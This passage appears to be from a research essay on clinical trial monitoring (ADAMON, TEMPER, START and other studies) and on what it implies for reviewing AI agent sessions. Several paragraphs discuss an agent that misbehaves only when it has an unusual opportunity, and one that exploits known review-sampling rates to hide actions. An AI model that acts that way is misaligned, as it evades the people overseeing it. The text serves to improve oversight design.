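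Tudur Smith and colleagues suspect that a lack of clinical knowledge led the monitors to miss the ineligible patients. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) describe a similar difficulty in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*. The two data managers who did the checking already worked on the trial, but one of their problems was having the knowledge needed to interpret medical records. They spent an average of 51 minutes on each participant and could not get 10% of the records they had asked for.

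Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, measured the errors that remained after monitors had checked the data. After three large trials ended, the researchers had more than three million values from 2,566 participants rechecked. They found that 0.27% of values were still wrong where monitors had originally verified everything, compared with 0.53% where monitors had verified only part of the data. Every site had errors. The researchers calculated that monitors had to verify about 370 values to avoid one additional error.

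"Partial" verification was fairly thorough in these trials. According to *Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, an appendix to Hamidi and colleagues' review, monitors verified everything for a quarter of participants and for the first ten at each site. For everyone else, they verified consent, eligibility, the first adverse event, all serious adverse events and the drug supplies. The small difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if monitors stopped checking the most important items.

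The difference gives a rough idea of how well the additional verification worked. If both groups started with similar error rates, the additional verification removed only about half of the errors it could have removed. But the researchers did not assign participants to the groups at random. Sites may have made more mistakes with their first ten participants, while staff were still learning the procedures, in which case the verification removed a larger share.

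Half is only an estimate, and there is no better one. Hamidi and colleagues looked for studies that had measured the sensitivity, or recall, of SDV and found none. Measuring it requires a source of truth independent of the people doing the checking. Tudur Smith and colleagues had such a source only for deaths, which they could check against the national register. The register contained a death that was missing from both versions of the trial's data. Using it cost about £2,000, compared with an estimated £21,000 to verify the same outcome at the hospitals.

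Reading every session doesn't show what share of the problems an automated reviewer catches (its recall), just as verifying every value doesn't show this for clinical trial monitors. Planted test cases measure recall only on constructed problems. Independent records, such as a cluster's own log of deleted jobs, could help measure it on real incidents, as the death register did for the cancer trial.

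### Why the trials' main results hardly changed

Despite these discrepancies, the British cancer trial's unverified and verified data led to the same conclusion. The verified data included 29 more deaths, but the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two treatment groups, was 1.18 in both versions. The errors were spread about evenly between the groups. Errors that are equally common in both groups mostly add noise to the comparison, while errors concentrated in one group can create a difference that isn't real.

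One of the trial's secondary results did change. The odds that a tumour would shrink were 2.45 times as high with the experimental treatment in the original data, and 1.67 times as high in the verified data. The figures differed mostly because the two versions included different scans. Both favour the experimental treatment, but nobody can say which is more accurate, because assessing a scan takes judgement and the monitors had missed some scans themselves.

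Verification also matters more when earlier checks are weak. Hamidi and colleagues describe a study of an HIV patient registry in which errors found by SDV would have affected the results. The registry had few other controls on its data.

Checking every record in the ovarian cancer trial ICON6 did not change the main result, but it exposed a mistake that many doctors had made independently. Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues (2019) describe the check in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*. The trial had gone well enough for AstraZeneca, the drug's maker, to prepare an application for approval, so contractors spent 594 visit days comparing forms with patients' notes. The hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse stayed at 0.57, but in each phase of treatment, doctors had recorded high blood pressure as less severe than it was in 12% of patients.

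The cause was a grading scale that had changed in 2009. Under the new version, a single reading of 140 over 90 counted as grade 2 high blood pressure, but many doctors were still using the old version, under which that reading would not have counted. They made the same mistake in every treatment group, so the comparison between groups was still valid, but the trial under-reported a known side effect of this class of drug.

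Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share a mistake like this. If the automated reviewer misreads the same rule, it won't catch the mistake even if it reads every session. A person who knows the rule could discover the problem from very few sessions. If 12% of sessions are affected, a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Checking only some of the participants would probably have been enough to find the grading problem in ICON6.

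A small selection is much less useful for finding rare events, and whether the main result changed is the wrong standard for that purpose. The appendix to Hamidi and colleagues' review includes a European registry of heart surgery on 1,703 patients with congenital defects. Checkers found no statistical difference between the verified and unverified data, yet seven deaths were missing from the unverified data. Seven missing deaths may make little difference to a comparison of surgical methods, but an AI company looking for seven sessions in which an agent did something dangerous would have missed all of them.

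## What was missed when trials cut human checking

Checking nearly every record shows how many problems people find, but not how many more would remain if they checked less. To learn that, researchers have to reduce checking at some sites, maintain it at others and compare the two groups. A few teams have done so.

### The ADAMON experiment

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the most thorough of these comparisons, a German study called ADAMON. The researchers randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials, 104 to extensive monitoring and 109 to a lighter, risk-adapted form. They assigned whole sites because a monitor who finds a problem retrains the staff, which affects every patient there.

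At the extensively monitored sites, monitors confirmed that every patient existed, checked every consent form and verified every value against its source. At the other sites, the amount of checking depended on the trial's risk class. A trial was low risk if its treatment was no riskier than ordinary care, its procedures were simple and reliable, and nothing else suggested danger to the patients or the results. It was high risk if the treatment was much riskier than ordinary care, or if it was somewhat riskier and there was another reason for concern. Trials in between were intermediate risk, and monitors assessed each site after its first one or two patients and again every year.

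| Risk-adapted monitoring | Low-risk trial | Intermediate trial, site without noticeable problems | Intermediate trial, site with noticeable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | One per site | Usually at least one a year | Usually at least three a year |
| Patient's existence and consent | All patients recruited by the visit | All patients | All patients |
| Other key data | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 50% of patients |
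| All remaining data | None | One patient | One patient |

Monitors also made extra visits when central monitoring revealed a problem.

Brosteanu and colleagues left out high-risk trials because even the risk-adapted plan called for almost as much checking of those trials as the extensive plan did. ADAMON therefore provides no evidence about cutting human checks in the riskiest trials. The risk classes were based on how much danger a trial added, though, and many patients in the included trials were very ill. One intermediate-risk trial treated infants born before 27 weeks, and another tried to prevent septic shock.

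To find out which problems remained after monitoring, auditors who had no part in the trials visited 156 of the sites, usually in pairs, and examined the files of 1,618 patients. They spent an average of 2.6 hours on each patient. They did not know how closely monitors had checked each site and could not see the monitors' reports. They looked for major or critical violations in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the trial's outcome, and reporting of serious adverse events. They did not count problems that site staff had already corrected.

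They found at least one such violation in 64.2% of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at risk-adapted sites. This difference probably came from the mix of trials rather than the monitoring method, because the rate varied from 18% in one trial to 99% in another and the trials did not contribute equally to the two groups. When Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites within each trial, the difference almost disappeared. The estimated effect was -0.04 on the logit scale, where zero means no difference (95% confidence interval -0.40 to 0.33). Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as risk-adapted monitoring, and 5.2 times as many in the low-risk trials.

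The researchers had expected to find violations in only 5% to 10% of patients. The rates were much higher, partly because the trials had complicated rules and the auditors applied them strictly. Of the 292 consent findings, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. The more worrying findings included 227 cases in which staff ignored a rule for adjusting the treatment, and 18 patients who did not belong to the group the trial was meant to study.

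The main result counts patients with at least one violation, so a patient with a misdated signature counts as much as one who received the wrong dose and then had an emergency that nobody reported. In one trial, the auditors found a violation in 67 of 68 patients, so the comparison there could not have shown a difference whatever the monitors did.

### How much worse the lighter method was allowed to be

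Brosteanu and colleagues set ADAMON's non-inferiority margin at 0.60 on the logit scale. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.60 to it multiplies the odds by about 1.82. If 60% of patients have a violation, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.82 gives 2.73, which corresponds to 73% of patients.

The same margin therefore means different things at different rates:

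| Patients with a violation under extensive monitoring | Highest rate the margin tolerates under lighter monitoring | Highest rate within ADAMON's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12% | 9% |
| 20% | 31% | 26% |
| 60% | 73% | 68% |

When the researchers planned the study, they expected the margin to allow a rise from 7% to 12% in the share of patients with a major violation. At the rates the auditors found, it allowed a rise from about 60% to 73%. Someone who would accept five more patients in every hundred with a major violation might well refuse to accept thirteen more.

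This mattered little, because the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.33, well inside the margin. Brosteanu and colleagues calculate that extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points. That would still be a fairly large number of patients, but the best estimate of the reduction is close to zero, and the lighter method took less than half the work.

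### Serious adverse events that nobody reported

The overall result hides a difference in the reporting of serious adverse events, one of the most important areas. Auditors found a violation in this area for 18.4% of patients under extensive monitoring and 18.1% under risk-adapted monitoring. In most of these violations, a site had either reported an event late or never reported it, and the two are not equally bad.

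| | Extensive | Risk-adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Patients audited | 755 | 863 |
| Events reported late | 105 | 112 |
| Events never reported | 23 | 50 |
| Never reported, as a share of late and unreported events | 18% | 31% |
| Never reported, per 100 patients audited | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The 18% is 23 of 128 events and the 31% is 50 of 162. Those totals leave out every event that a site reported on time, so the share of all serious adverse events that lightly monitored sites failed to report must be below 31%. Calculating it would require the total number of events. When a site failed to report an event promptly, the event was more likely to stay unreported under lighter monitoring. Brosteanu and colleagues take this as a sign that monitors prompted sites to send in reports they had forgotten.

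The number of unreported events per patient was also nearly twice as high, although this comparison is crude because the mix of trials differed between the groups. If the events were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 18% and 31% in only about one in 80 studies. But events from the same site are not independent, and the researchers reported no test of this difference. The evidence is suggestive, and I-SPY COVID and the British cancer trial support it, because in both, people who opened the medical records found events that nobody had entered.

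A sponsor needs to hear about serious adverse events because other participants may face the same danger. In ADAMON, the researchers' main outcome measure could not register a doubling of the serious adverse events that were never reported to the sponsor. An AI company that tracks only the share of sessions with some problem could make the same mistake.

### What the extra monitoring achieved

More monitoring did not seem to prevent violations. Under either method, patients who joined later at a site had about as many violations as those who joined earlier, even though monitors had by then had time to correct the staff. Brosteanu and colleagues add that some sponsors responded weakly to their monitors' reports.

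The groups may have come out equal because half the checking is enough, or because neither amount did much good. ADAMON can't fully settle which explanation is right, because it had no group of sites without visits. The researchers say they have not shown that sponsors can do without visits. There is some evidence that monitoring helped repair problems, at least with consent. Monitors reported 432 consent problems in patients whom the auditors later checked, and the auditors no longer found 298 of them. The share that disappeared was slightly higher under risk-adapted monitoring.

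Extensive monitoring did give sponsors more knowledge of individual cases. Monitors reported problems in 62% of all patients at the extensively monitored sites and in 33% at the others, where they had not looked at most patients. Among the patients they checked in every area, the figures were 62% and 64%. Sponsors could accurately estimate how common problems were from the smaller sample, but they could not tell which of the unchecked patients had one. Similarly, a company can estimate how often agent sessions go wrong by reading a sample, but if it has to undo the damage in each bad session, reading only a sample will leave most of that damage in place.

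*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports on 43 studies at the University Hospital Basel, which adopted ADAMON's lighter approach. Monitors made 214 visits and recorded 2,961 findings, 95% of which concerned administration or patients' rights. In interviews, the three monitors said they feared missing systematic errors because they visited so seldom. A monitor who checks a fifth of a site's patients should notice an error that affects most patients there. But if staff start making the error after the monitor's only visit, nobody will notice it unless it shows in the data sent to the trial's office.

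### OPTIMON and the combined estimate

Lighter monitoring did less well in OPTIMON, a similar French study. Its team has presented the results at conferences but not published a full report. The figures are available from Klatte, who obtained them for a systematic review by Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence.

The OPTIMON team randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies to risk-based or full monitoring, and 68 of the sites, with 759 participants, contributed data. After monitoring, 40% of participants at the risk-based sites still had a major problem, compared with 34% at the sites with full monitoring. The team had set a non-inferiority margin of 11% for the relative difference. The estimate was 8%, but the upper confidence limit was 22%, so the team could not show non-inferiority. This doesn't prove that risk-based monitoring is worse, since a study of this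 size could easily have missed the target even if the methods were equally good.

The verdict also depended on the margin. The relative difference appears to compare the shares of participants without a major problem, which were 60% in one group and 66% in the other. If so, the upper limit of 22% corresponds to major problems in about 48% of participants. Starting from 34% with major problems, ADAMON's margin would also have allowed 48%, so the result that failed under one trial's margin would have been borderline under ADAMON's.

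OPTIMON's largest difference was in eligibility. Auditing staff found major eligibility problems in 12% of participants under risk-based monitoring and 6% under full monitoring. Consent problems were less common under risk-based monitoring, at 7% compared with 10%. The risk-based sites had used a modified consent form that staff could check remotely, and those checks caught 80% of the problems with the forms. Klatte suggests that eligibility suffered because confirming it usually means reading a lot of the patient's records. This makes sense, but ADAMON's auditors did not find more eligibility violations under risk-adapted monitoring, where they recorded them in 19% of patients, than under extensive monitoring, where they recorded them in 22%.

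Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines the two studies, which together covered 2,377 participants. The risk of a major or critical finding under risk-based monitoring was 1.03 times the risk under extensive monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate, one step below the top, because the interval is wide.

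Cochrane's summary states with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is not inferior. That is a little too strong. A ratio of 1.33 would mean a third more participants with a major finding, for example 45% instead of OPTIMON's 34%. Later in the review, Klatte and her co-authors write more cautiously that formally demonstrating non-inferiority would need more studies, which fits the numbers better. The two studies together give no good reason to think that lighter monitoring is worse overall, but they can't rule out that it is moderately worse. Neither study included trials from its own highest risk class.

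### What annual visits added in START

START was an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) tested whether annual monitoring visits to START's sites were worthwhile. Of the 196 sites, which had 4,371 participants in total, 99 were randomly assigned to receive visits and 97 to receive none. Central staff monitored the data from every site, and local staff checked their own site's work twice a year.

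An AI company is in a similar position when it already has an automated reviewer and asks employees to watch their own agents. The company wants to know what it would gain if trained outsiders also read some of the sessions.

| Participants with a major or critical finding | Annual visits (2,107 participants) | No annual visits (2,264 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the problems below or a treatment the protocol did not allow | 134 (6.4%) | 85 (3.8%) |
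| Consent violation | 56 | 41 |
| Eligibility violation | 12 | 1 |
| Main trial outcome reported more than six months late | 23 | 16 |
| Other severe event or unplanned hospital stay reported more than six months late | 34 | 19 |
| Altered or fraudulent data | 0 | 0 |

This table counts problems that monitoring found, so higher numbers with visits favour the visits. In ADAMON, higher numbers were worse because auditors counted the problems that remained after monitoring. In START, nobody audited the sites afterwards, and Wyman Engen and colleagues compared what the two kinds of monitoring had found. Because they chose the sites at random, underlying problems were probably about equally common in both groups. If so, most of the extra problems found with visits are ones that central and local checks would have missed, and those checks alone found about 59% as many affected participants as the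 same checks with visits added.

Many of the extra findings were not very serious. The most common consent violation was a missing signature page from the latest version of the form, and when staff followed up, they found nobody who had not properly agreed to take part. Sites had also recorded consent so inconsistently that the researchers had to change the definition of a violation during the study.

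There were 12 eligibility violations at the visited sites and 1 at the others, the largest relative difference in the study. Eligibility is also where OPTIMON's lighter method did worse. The odds ratio was 12.2, but the estimate is extremely rough because there were so few cases (confidence interval 1.8 to 85.2). Site staff were the first to notice 38% of the eligibility violations, so the visiting monitors did not discover all of them.

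The visits took 16,599 hours of work and cost just over $2 million, including travel. Assuming the visited sites would have had the same rate of findings as the others without the visits, the visits revealed problems in about 55 additional participants, at roughly $37,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to START, which seems right given what the problems were.

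Cochrane goes further and says that none of the findings missed without visits had a serious impact on patient safety or the trial's validity. Nobody examined the missed findings, so this is an inference from the extra findings at visited sites. Those are a good guide to the usual kind of missed problem, but not to unusual ones such as fraud. Even if the monitors would have recognised any fraud they encountered, finding none at 99 sites is compatible with fraud at up to 3% of sites.

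### Verifying only the most important values

Sponsors can also keep the visits but verify fewer values at each one. Klatte describes a French study, MONITORING, in which researchers processed the same forms from 126 patients in two ways. Monitors verified every value in one version, and in the other only the key ones, which covered consent, eligibility, patients' main characteristics at the start, the trial's main outcome and serious adverse events. Data managers then checked both versions for missing and inconsistent values.

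At the end, 1.47% of all values and 0.78% of key values differed between the targeted and fully verified versions. The researchers counted every difference as an error in the targeted version. But monitors had verified the key values in both versions, so skipped checks can't explain those differences. Some probably arose because people checked or corrected the same value differently on different occasions. The comparison may also understate the errors that targeted checking leaves behind, since a monitor verifying a key value could notice and correct a mistake next to it that the targeted method was supposed to leave alone.

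Targeted verification saved less work than expected. Monitors spent 140 hours on verification instead of 317, but data managers later had to send the sites 587 more queries about values that looked wrong. At the researchers' estimate of 30 minutes to settle each query, targeted verification cost €3,081 more than full verification. It would have saved time only if each query had taken less than about 18 minutes. An AI company could have the same problem if it skips reading sessions and its engineers then have to work out, weeks later, why something broke.

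*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023), a larger comparison with more encouraging results, describes four similar trials whose data people verified again after the trials had ended.

| Values still wrong after the trial | Classic monitoring | Risk-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| All values | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| Values most important for judging whether the treatment works | 0.28% | 0.15% |
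| Values most important for judging its safety | 0.67% | 0.49% |

Risk-based monitoring left three more errors per 10,000 values overall, but fewer among the values that mattered most. The safety difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that risk-based monitoring improves the quality of the most important data, which is plausible because monitors with less to check can concentrate on those data. However, the comparison was not randomized, and the trials may have differed in other ways that affected their error rates.

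### Comparing two checks when both miss things

Hamidi and colleagues object to this whole body of evidence because all 16 quantitative studies in their review of source data verification (SDV) compared one fallible check with another. Without an absolute measure of what SDV misses, they argue, a sponsor who cuts it doesn't know the risk that critical findings will go undetected. They consider such cuts contrary to good clinical practice. They also note that a trial must keep calibration records for its measuring devices but needs nothing similar for the people who verify its data.

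Lighter monitoring may do so well in comparisons because full verification misses a lot, so a sponsor who gives up part of it loses little. If so, the results are stronger evidence that the old method is weak than that the new one is good.

The objection is right about absolute risk, but it does not invalidate ADAMON. If the auditors noticed only 70% of violations in both groups of sites, they would undercount both equally, and the ratio between the groups would still be correct. The ratio would be misleading only if they missed a larger share in one group, and Brosteanu and colleagues guarded against that by not telling them which group a site was in. An unknown miss rate is also no argument for returning to full verification, because its miss rate is also unknown.

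Hamidi and colleagues' objection is much stronger for violations that the auditors could hardly notice. If a doctor invented a patient's blood pressure and wrote it in the medical record, the trial's database would match the record, and neither the monitor nor the auditor would find a discrepancy. The results would show a rate of zero for this violation in both groups, whatever the real rates were.

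ADAMON gives enough information to estimate roughly what share of consent problems the monitors caught. They reported 432 problems, and the auditors found 76 more in patients for whom the monitors had reported none. If all of these were real, the monitors caught 432 of 508 known problems, or 85%. The true figure is lower if there were problems that neither group found. Consent is also one of the easier things to check, because the reviewer only has to see whether the form is properly signed and dated.

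There is less information about critical errors. Klatte cites a study by Yamada and colleagues in which remote, risk-based monitoring detected 92.9% of critical process errors (confidence interval 68.5% to 98.7%). Those figures match 13 errors detected out of 14. Even if full on-site verification had found every critical error, a sample that small is consistent with remote monitoring missing anywhere from one in 77 to nearly one in three.

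### From common violations to rare catastrophes

An AI company could run its own version of ADAMON for ordinary misconduct. It could assign some teams' agents to heavy human review and others to light review, then have people who don't know the assignments examine random sessions from both groups. Zhang found severe overstatement of success in around 2% of coding sessions. If such cases remained uncorrected in 2% of sessions under heavy review and 4% under light review, examiners would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 1,100 sessions from each group. They would need more if the problems were concentrated in a few teams. The company would also have to keep the groups from influencing each other, since fixing the model after one team's incident would change every other team's agents.

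The same experiment is not feasible for the worst failures. To detect a rise from one session in a million to two in a million with the same reliability, people would have to examine about 24 million sessions in each group.

ADAMON was far too small to find such a rise. If a disastrous violation affected one patient in 10,000 under extensive monitoring and one in 1,000 under lighter monitoring, it would be ten times as likely under lighter monitoring. Yet there would be a 42% chance that the auditors found no case at all among the 863 patients in that group. Finding one or two cases would not noticeably change the main result, because 511 of those patients had some major violation.

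Equal rates of common violations can still be evidence about rare ones if both have the same causes. An agent that often skips permission checks is probably more likely to delete something irreplaceable, and a review that limits skipped checks should reduce that danger too. The inference fails for an agent that behaves well in ordinary sessions and misbehaves only when it has an unusual opportunity. Such an agent might commit very few common violations, and their rate would be no guide to what it would do when it had that opportunity.

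For catastrophic events, a company would also have to replace the relative non-inferiority margin with a limit on the number of events per year, chosen according to the harm that one event could do. ADAMON's margin allowed the odds of a violation to rise by a factor of 1.82. Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each transcript is one session and a catastrophe happens once in a million sessions, the same margin would allow 41 to 82 additional catastrophes on that platform every week.

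The exclusion of high-risk trials applies more directly to AI agents. Brosteanu and colleagues' scheme kept nearly complete checking for the highest-risk class, so their results don't support light human review of agents that can do great and irreversible damage. The results are much better support for reading very little of what an agent does when it can only edit files in a closed-off copy of a project.

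ADAMON's sites also did not know how closely they would be checked. Their sponsors told them about the study and the coming audits but not which group they were in, although staff may have guessed from the number of visits. Honest staff would have had little use for this information, but an agent that wanted to hide something could use it and might not need to guess. Anthropic has published the shares of different kinds of internal traffic that its automated reviewers read, some as low as 0.02%, and later models may well learn those figures from their training data.

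## How well warning signs pick out the cases worth examining

A sponsor that sends monitors to fewer sites has to choose which sites they visit. Most UK trial units use triggers to choose, and AI companies use their automated reviewers' flags in much the same way. Either method is useful only if the cases it picks contain more problems than the cases it does not pick.

### Ranking cases and setting a threshold

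Selecting cases by score means scoring and ranking every case, then examining those above a threshold. The score may be a count of triggers or a model's estimate of how suspicious a session looks.

To find out whether the score works, people have to examine cases on both sides of the threshold. If they find a problem in 30% of the selected cases and 10% of the others, problems are three times as common among the selected cases, a risk ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means that choosing cases at random would have worked just as well. The ratio can run into the thousands when problems are rare, but it can't go far above 1 when they are very common. If 80% of the unselected cases have a problem, for example, it can't exceed 1.25.

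Researchers often summarize how well a score works by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a problem scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that is no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. It covers every possible threshold, but people who can read only a few cases care about the top of the ranking.

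Suppose two automated reviewers each rank 50 million sessions, a handful of which are dangerous, and both have an AUC of 0.93. Reviewer A scatters the dangerous sessions evenly through its top 14%, or seven million sessions. Reviewer B gives each dangerous session an 86% chance of landing at the very top and otherwise ranks it at random. People who read only the top 50 sessions would have an 86% chance of catching any particular dangerous session with reviewer B, but about a one in 140,000 chance with reviewer A.

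### TEMPER's 42 pairs of sites

In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) describe TEMPER, a study that tested triggers in three large British cancer trials. Every few months, staff at the trials' office met to see which triggers each site had set off. The triggers included late forms, missing values, queries unanswered for months, breaches of the protocol, and unusually many or few serious adverse events. Staff could also add a "general concern", for instance after a worrying contact with the site.

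The staff then chose sites to visit, mostly those with the highest trigger scores. For each one, software proposed a partner site that the staff would not normally have visited then. The partner had a similar number of patients and had been in the trial for about as long, but its trigger score was as low as possible. Monitors made the same planned checks at both sites, usually within four weeks of each other. The triggered sites averaged a score of 4.0 and their partners 0.8.

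Stenning and colleagues counted only problems that neither central monitoring nor an earlier visit had revealed. This was the right thing to count, since a sponsor doesn't need to visit a site to find problems it already knows about.

| Sites with at least one new finding of this kind | Triggered (42 sites) | Untriggered (42 sites) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 37 (88.1%) | 34 (81.0%) | 1.1 |
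| Major or critical, leaving out re-consent | 36 (85.7%) | 25 (59.5%) | 1.4 |
| Major or critical, leaving out all consent findings | 29 (69.0%) | 19 (45.2%) | 1.5 |
| Critical | 15 (36%) | 8 (19%) | 1.9 |
| Critical, leaving out re-consent | 12 (29%) | 5 (12%) | 2.4 |

The triggers barely worked on the main measure, shown in the top row. The difference was 7.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval -8.3 to 22.5), and the researchers had hoped for at least 30.

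Findings about re-consent account for much of this disappointing result. When a sponsor learns something new about a drug's side effects, it may ask participants to sign a new consent form, and many sites were slow to arrange this. The new information was typically minor. Excluding the re-consent findings increased the difference to 26.2 points (8.0 to 44.4). An independent committee had recommended the exclusion before anyone ran the first analysis, so it was not chosen afterwards to improve the result.

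The main measure also could not have shown a large difference in the triggers' favor, because 81% of untriggered sites had new findings. The highest possible risk ratio was 1.23. Critical findings are a better test because they were rarer. They were about twice as common at triggered sites, although the interval for that difference (-2 to 35 points) includes zero.

Some features of the design favoured the triggers. The partner sites had lower scores than a typical unvisited site, and the monitors knew which visits were triggered and checked more consent forms at those sites. On the other hand, up to half of the triggered sites in each trial were ones that staff would not normally have visited. Overall, the triggers probably carried some information, but not much.

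Suppose a sponsor has 100 sites and can visit only ten. If critical problems are as common as in TEMPER, about 21 of the sites have one. Visiting ten sites at random would find about two of these, while using triggers to choose the ten would find three or four and miss about 17.

Only three triggers had any predictive value: slow answers to data queries, protocol breaches, and the staff's general concern. Even these are doubtful, because the researchers tested many combinations of trigger and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests. No way of combining the triggers did better than the overall division into triggered and untriggered sites. Before most visits, staff at the trials' office also rated the site on a questionnaire, and their ratings had no clear linear relationship to what the monitors found, which makes the result for general concern harder to trust.

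Neither high recruitment nor late forms, both common triggers, had clear value. A sponsor may still want to visit its largest sites, because a problem there affects more patients, but it has no reason to expect them to be worse run. The triggers for high or low rates of serious adverse events went off too rarely for the researchers to judge them. Monitors were less likely to find serious problems at sites where the research nurse handled more of the trial's tasks, and this was one of the better predictors, although it was not a trigger.

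If monitors had visited only triggered sites, nobody would have noticed how weak the triggers were. The monitors would have found new major or critical problems at 37 of 42 sites (88%), and the trial teams could reasonably have concluded that the triggers worked well. Similarly, an AI company that reads only flagged sessions learns its reviewer's precision, but it can't tell whether problems were less common in the sessions nobody read.

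Some standard statistics can mislead even when people visit both groups. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* that TEMPER's triggers had a sensitivity of 52%. Half of the visited sites were triggered, so a coin toss would have had a sensitivity of 50%. In a trial that visits a tenth of its sites, the same triggers would lead monitors to only about 11% of the sites with a new major or critical problem.

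### Finding sites whose data look unusual

Most of TEMPER's triggers compared a single figure for each site, such as the share of late forms or the number of protocol breaches, with a set limit. Central statistical monitoring instead searches patient data for unusual patterns. It relies on the assumption, set out in *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, that a badly calibrated device or a misunderstood protocol will affect many patients at a site and so make its data differ from other sites' data.

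The software compares each site with the others in many ways. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* lists comparisons of averages, spread, and how closely pairs of measurements are related. Repeated measurements that are too similar can also be a warning. Each comparison produces a p-value, which is the probability that a site with nothing wrong would differ from the others at least as much as this one does.

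A single low p-value is weak evidence of a problem when the software runs so many tests. If it ran 100 independent tests on a good site and treated any p-value below 0.05 as suspicious, the site would fail about five of them on average and have a 99% chance of failing at least one. The tool described in *FDA experiences with a centralized statistical monitoring tool* therefore combines a site's p-values into one and takes the negative base-10 logarithm of the result as the site's score. A combined p-value of 0.001 gives a score of 3, and one of 0.000001 gives 6. The tool ranks the sites by score.

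*Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* describes a system in which an unusual result creates a risk signal. The study team closes the signal if they see a harmless explanation, such as a clinic that treats older patients, and otherwise investigates.

Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, tested this approach in a large international trial. A senior monitor visited 12 sites with high statistical scores and nine with low scores that the trial's teams in those countries had picked as potentially problematic. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites but only two of the nine others, so the scores identified problem sites much better than the teams' judgment did. A gap that wide would arise by chance in about one in 450 such studies.

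Almost all of these problems were minor, though, and Knott and colleagues call them signs of "sloppy practice". The statistics had picked the only site with serious findings, but one case is far too few to show that the method can find serious problems. Monitors who expect sloppiness are also more likely to find it, and Klatte points out that it wasn't feasible to keep the monitors in such studies from knowing why they were visiting a site.

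Cochrane combines Knott's study with TEMPER and estimates a risk ratio of 1.83 in favour of triggered visits (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 6.55). Without TEMPER's re-consent findings, the ratio is 2.04 (0.77 to 5.38). Both intervals include 1, and Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

The combined figure doesn't represent either study well, because the ratio was 1.1 in TEMPER and 4.1 in Knott's. It also counts the problems at all 13 of Knott's sites as major or critical, although Knott and colleagues describe those at 12 of the sites as minor. Klatte's team received some results directly from Knott's, which may explain the discrepancy. If it doesn't, the combined figure mixes serious problems with minor ones, and TEMPER alone is the better guide.

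Other tests of central statistical monitoring have produced better results. Cragg and colleagues reviewed 30 reports on methods, mostly statistical, for choosing which sites to check. In the best result, from Desmet and colleagues, the software flagged 10 of 12 sites with atypical data on patients' vital signs and wrongly flagged only two of 206 others, a risk ratio of 86. But Desmet and colleagues did not make clear how they established which sites were atypical, and atypical data may have an innocent cause.

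Lindblad and colleagues used a much better standard of truth, the results of regulatory inspections. Their method had flagged five of the six sites where inspectors found serious problems. But inspectors had visited only 21 of the 413 sites, so nobody knows how many good sites the method would have flagged or how many bad ones it missed among the rest.

Of the 21 reports that assessed how well a method worked, nine had no information on whether the flagged sites really had problems, and TEMPER was the only controlled study designed in advance to test whether a method sends monitors to the right sites. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method was yet reliable enough to justify wider adoption.

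The more recent *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* examines whether data from 1,111 sites in 159 trials became more like other sites' data after the software flagged them and study teams followed up. It is hard to tell from flagged sites alone whether flagging helped, because a site that has an extreme score in March partly through bad luck will probably have a less extreme one in June even if nobody intervenes. Improvement at flagged sites also doesn't show how many troubled sites the software never flagged.

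An AI company could compare agents in the same way, looking for those that touch unusual files or contact unusual addresses. But most of its agents are copies of a few models, so a fault they all share would look normal. Trials have the same weakness when sites share a mistake, as with the outdated blood-pressure scale in ICON6. A company could partly get around this by comparing a new model's sessions with its predecessor's. The method also needs a pattern spread over many cases, because one unreported seizure at a site or one terrible action by an agent will hardly affect the statistics.

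### MASAI, where a score decides how many people look

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second reading. Software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. On mammograms scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after their own first reading. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

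The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

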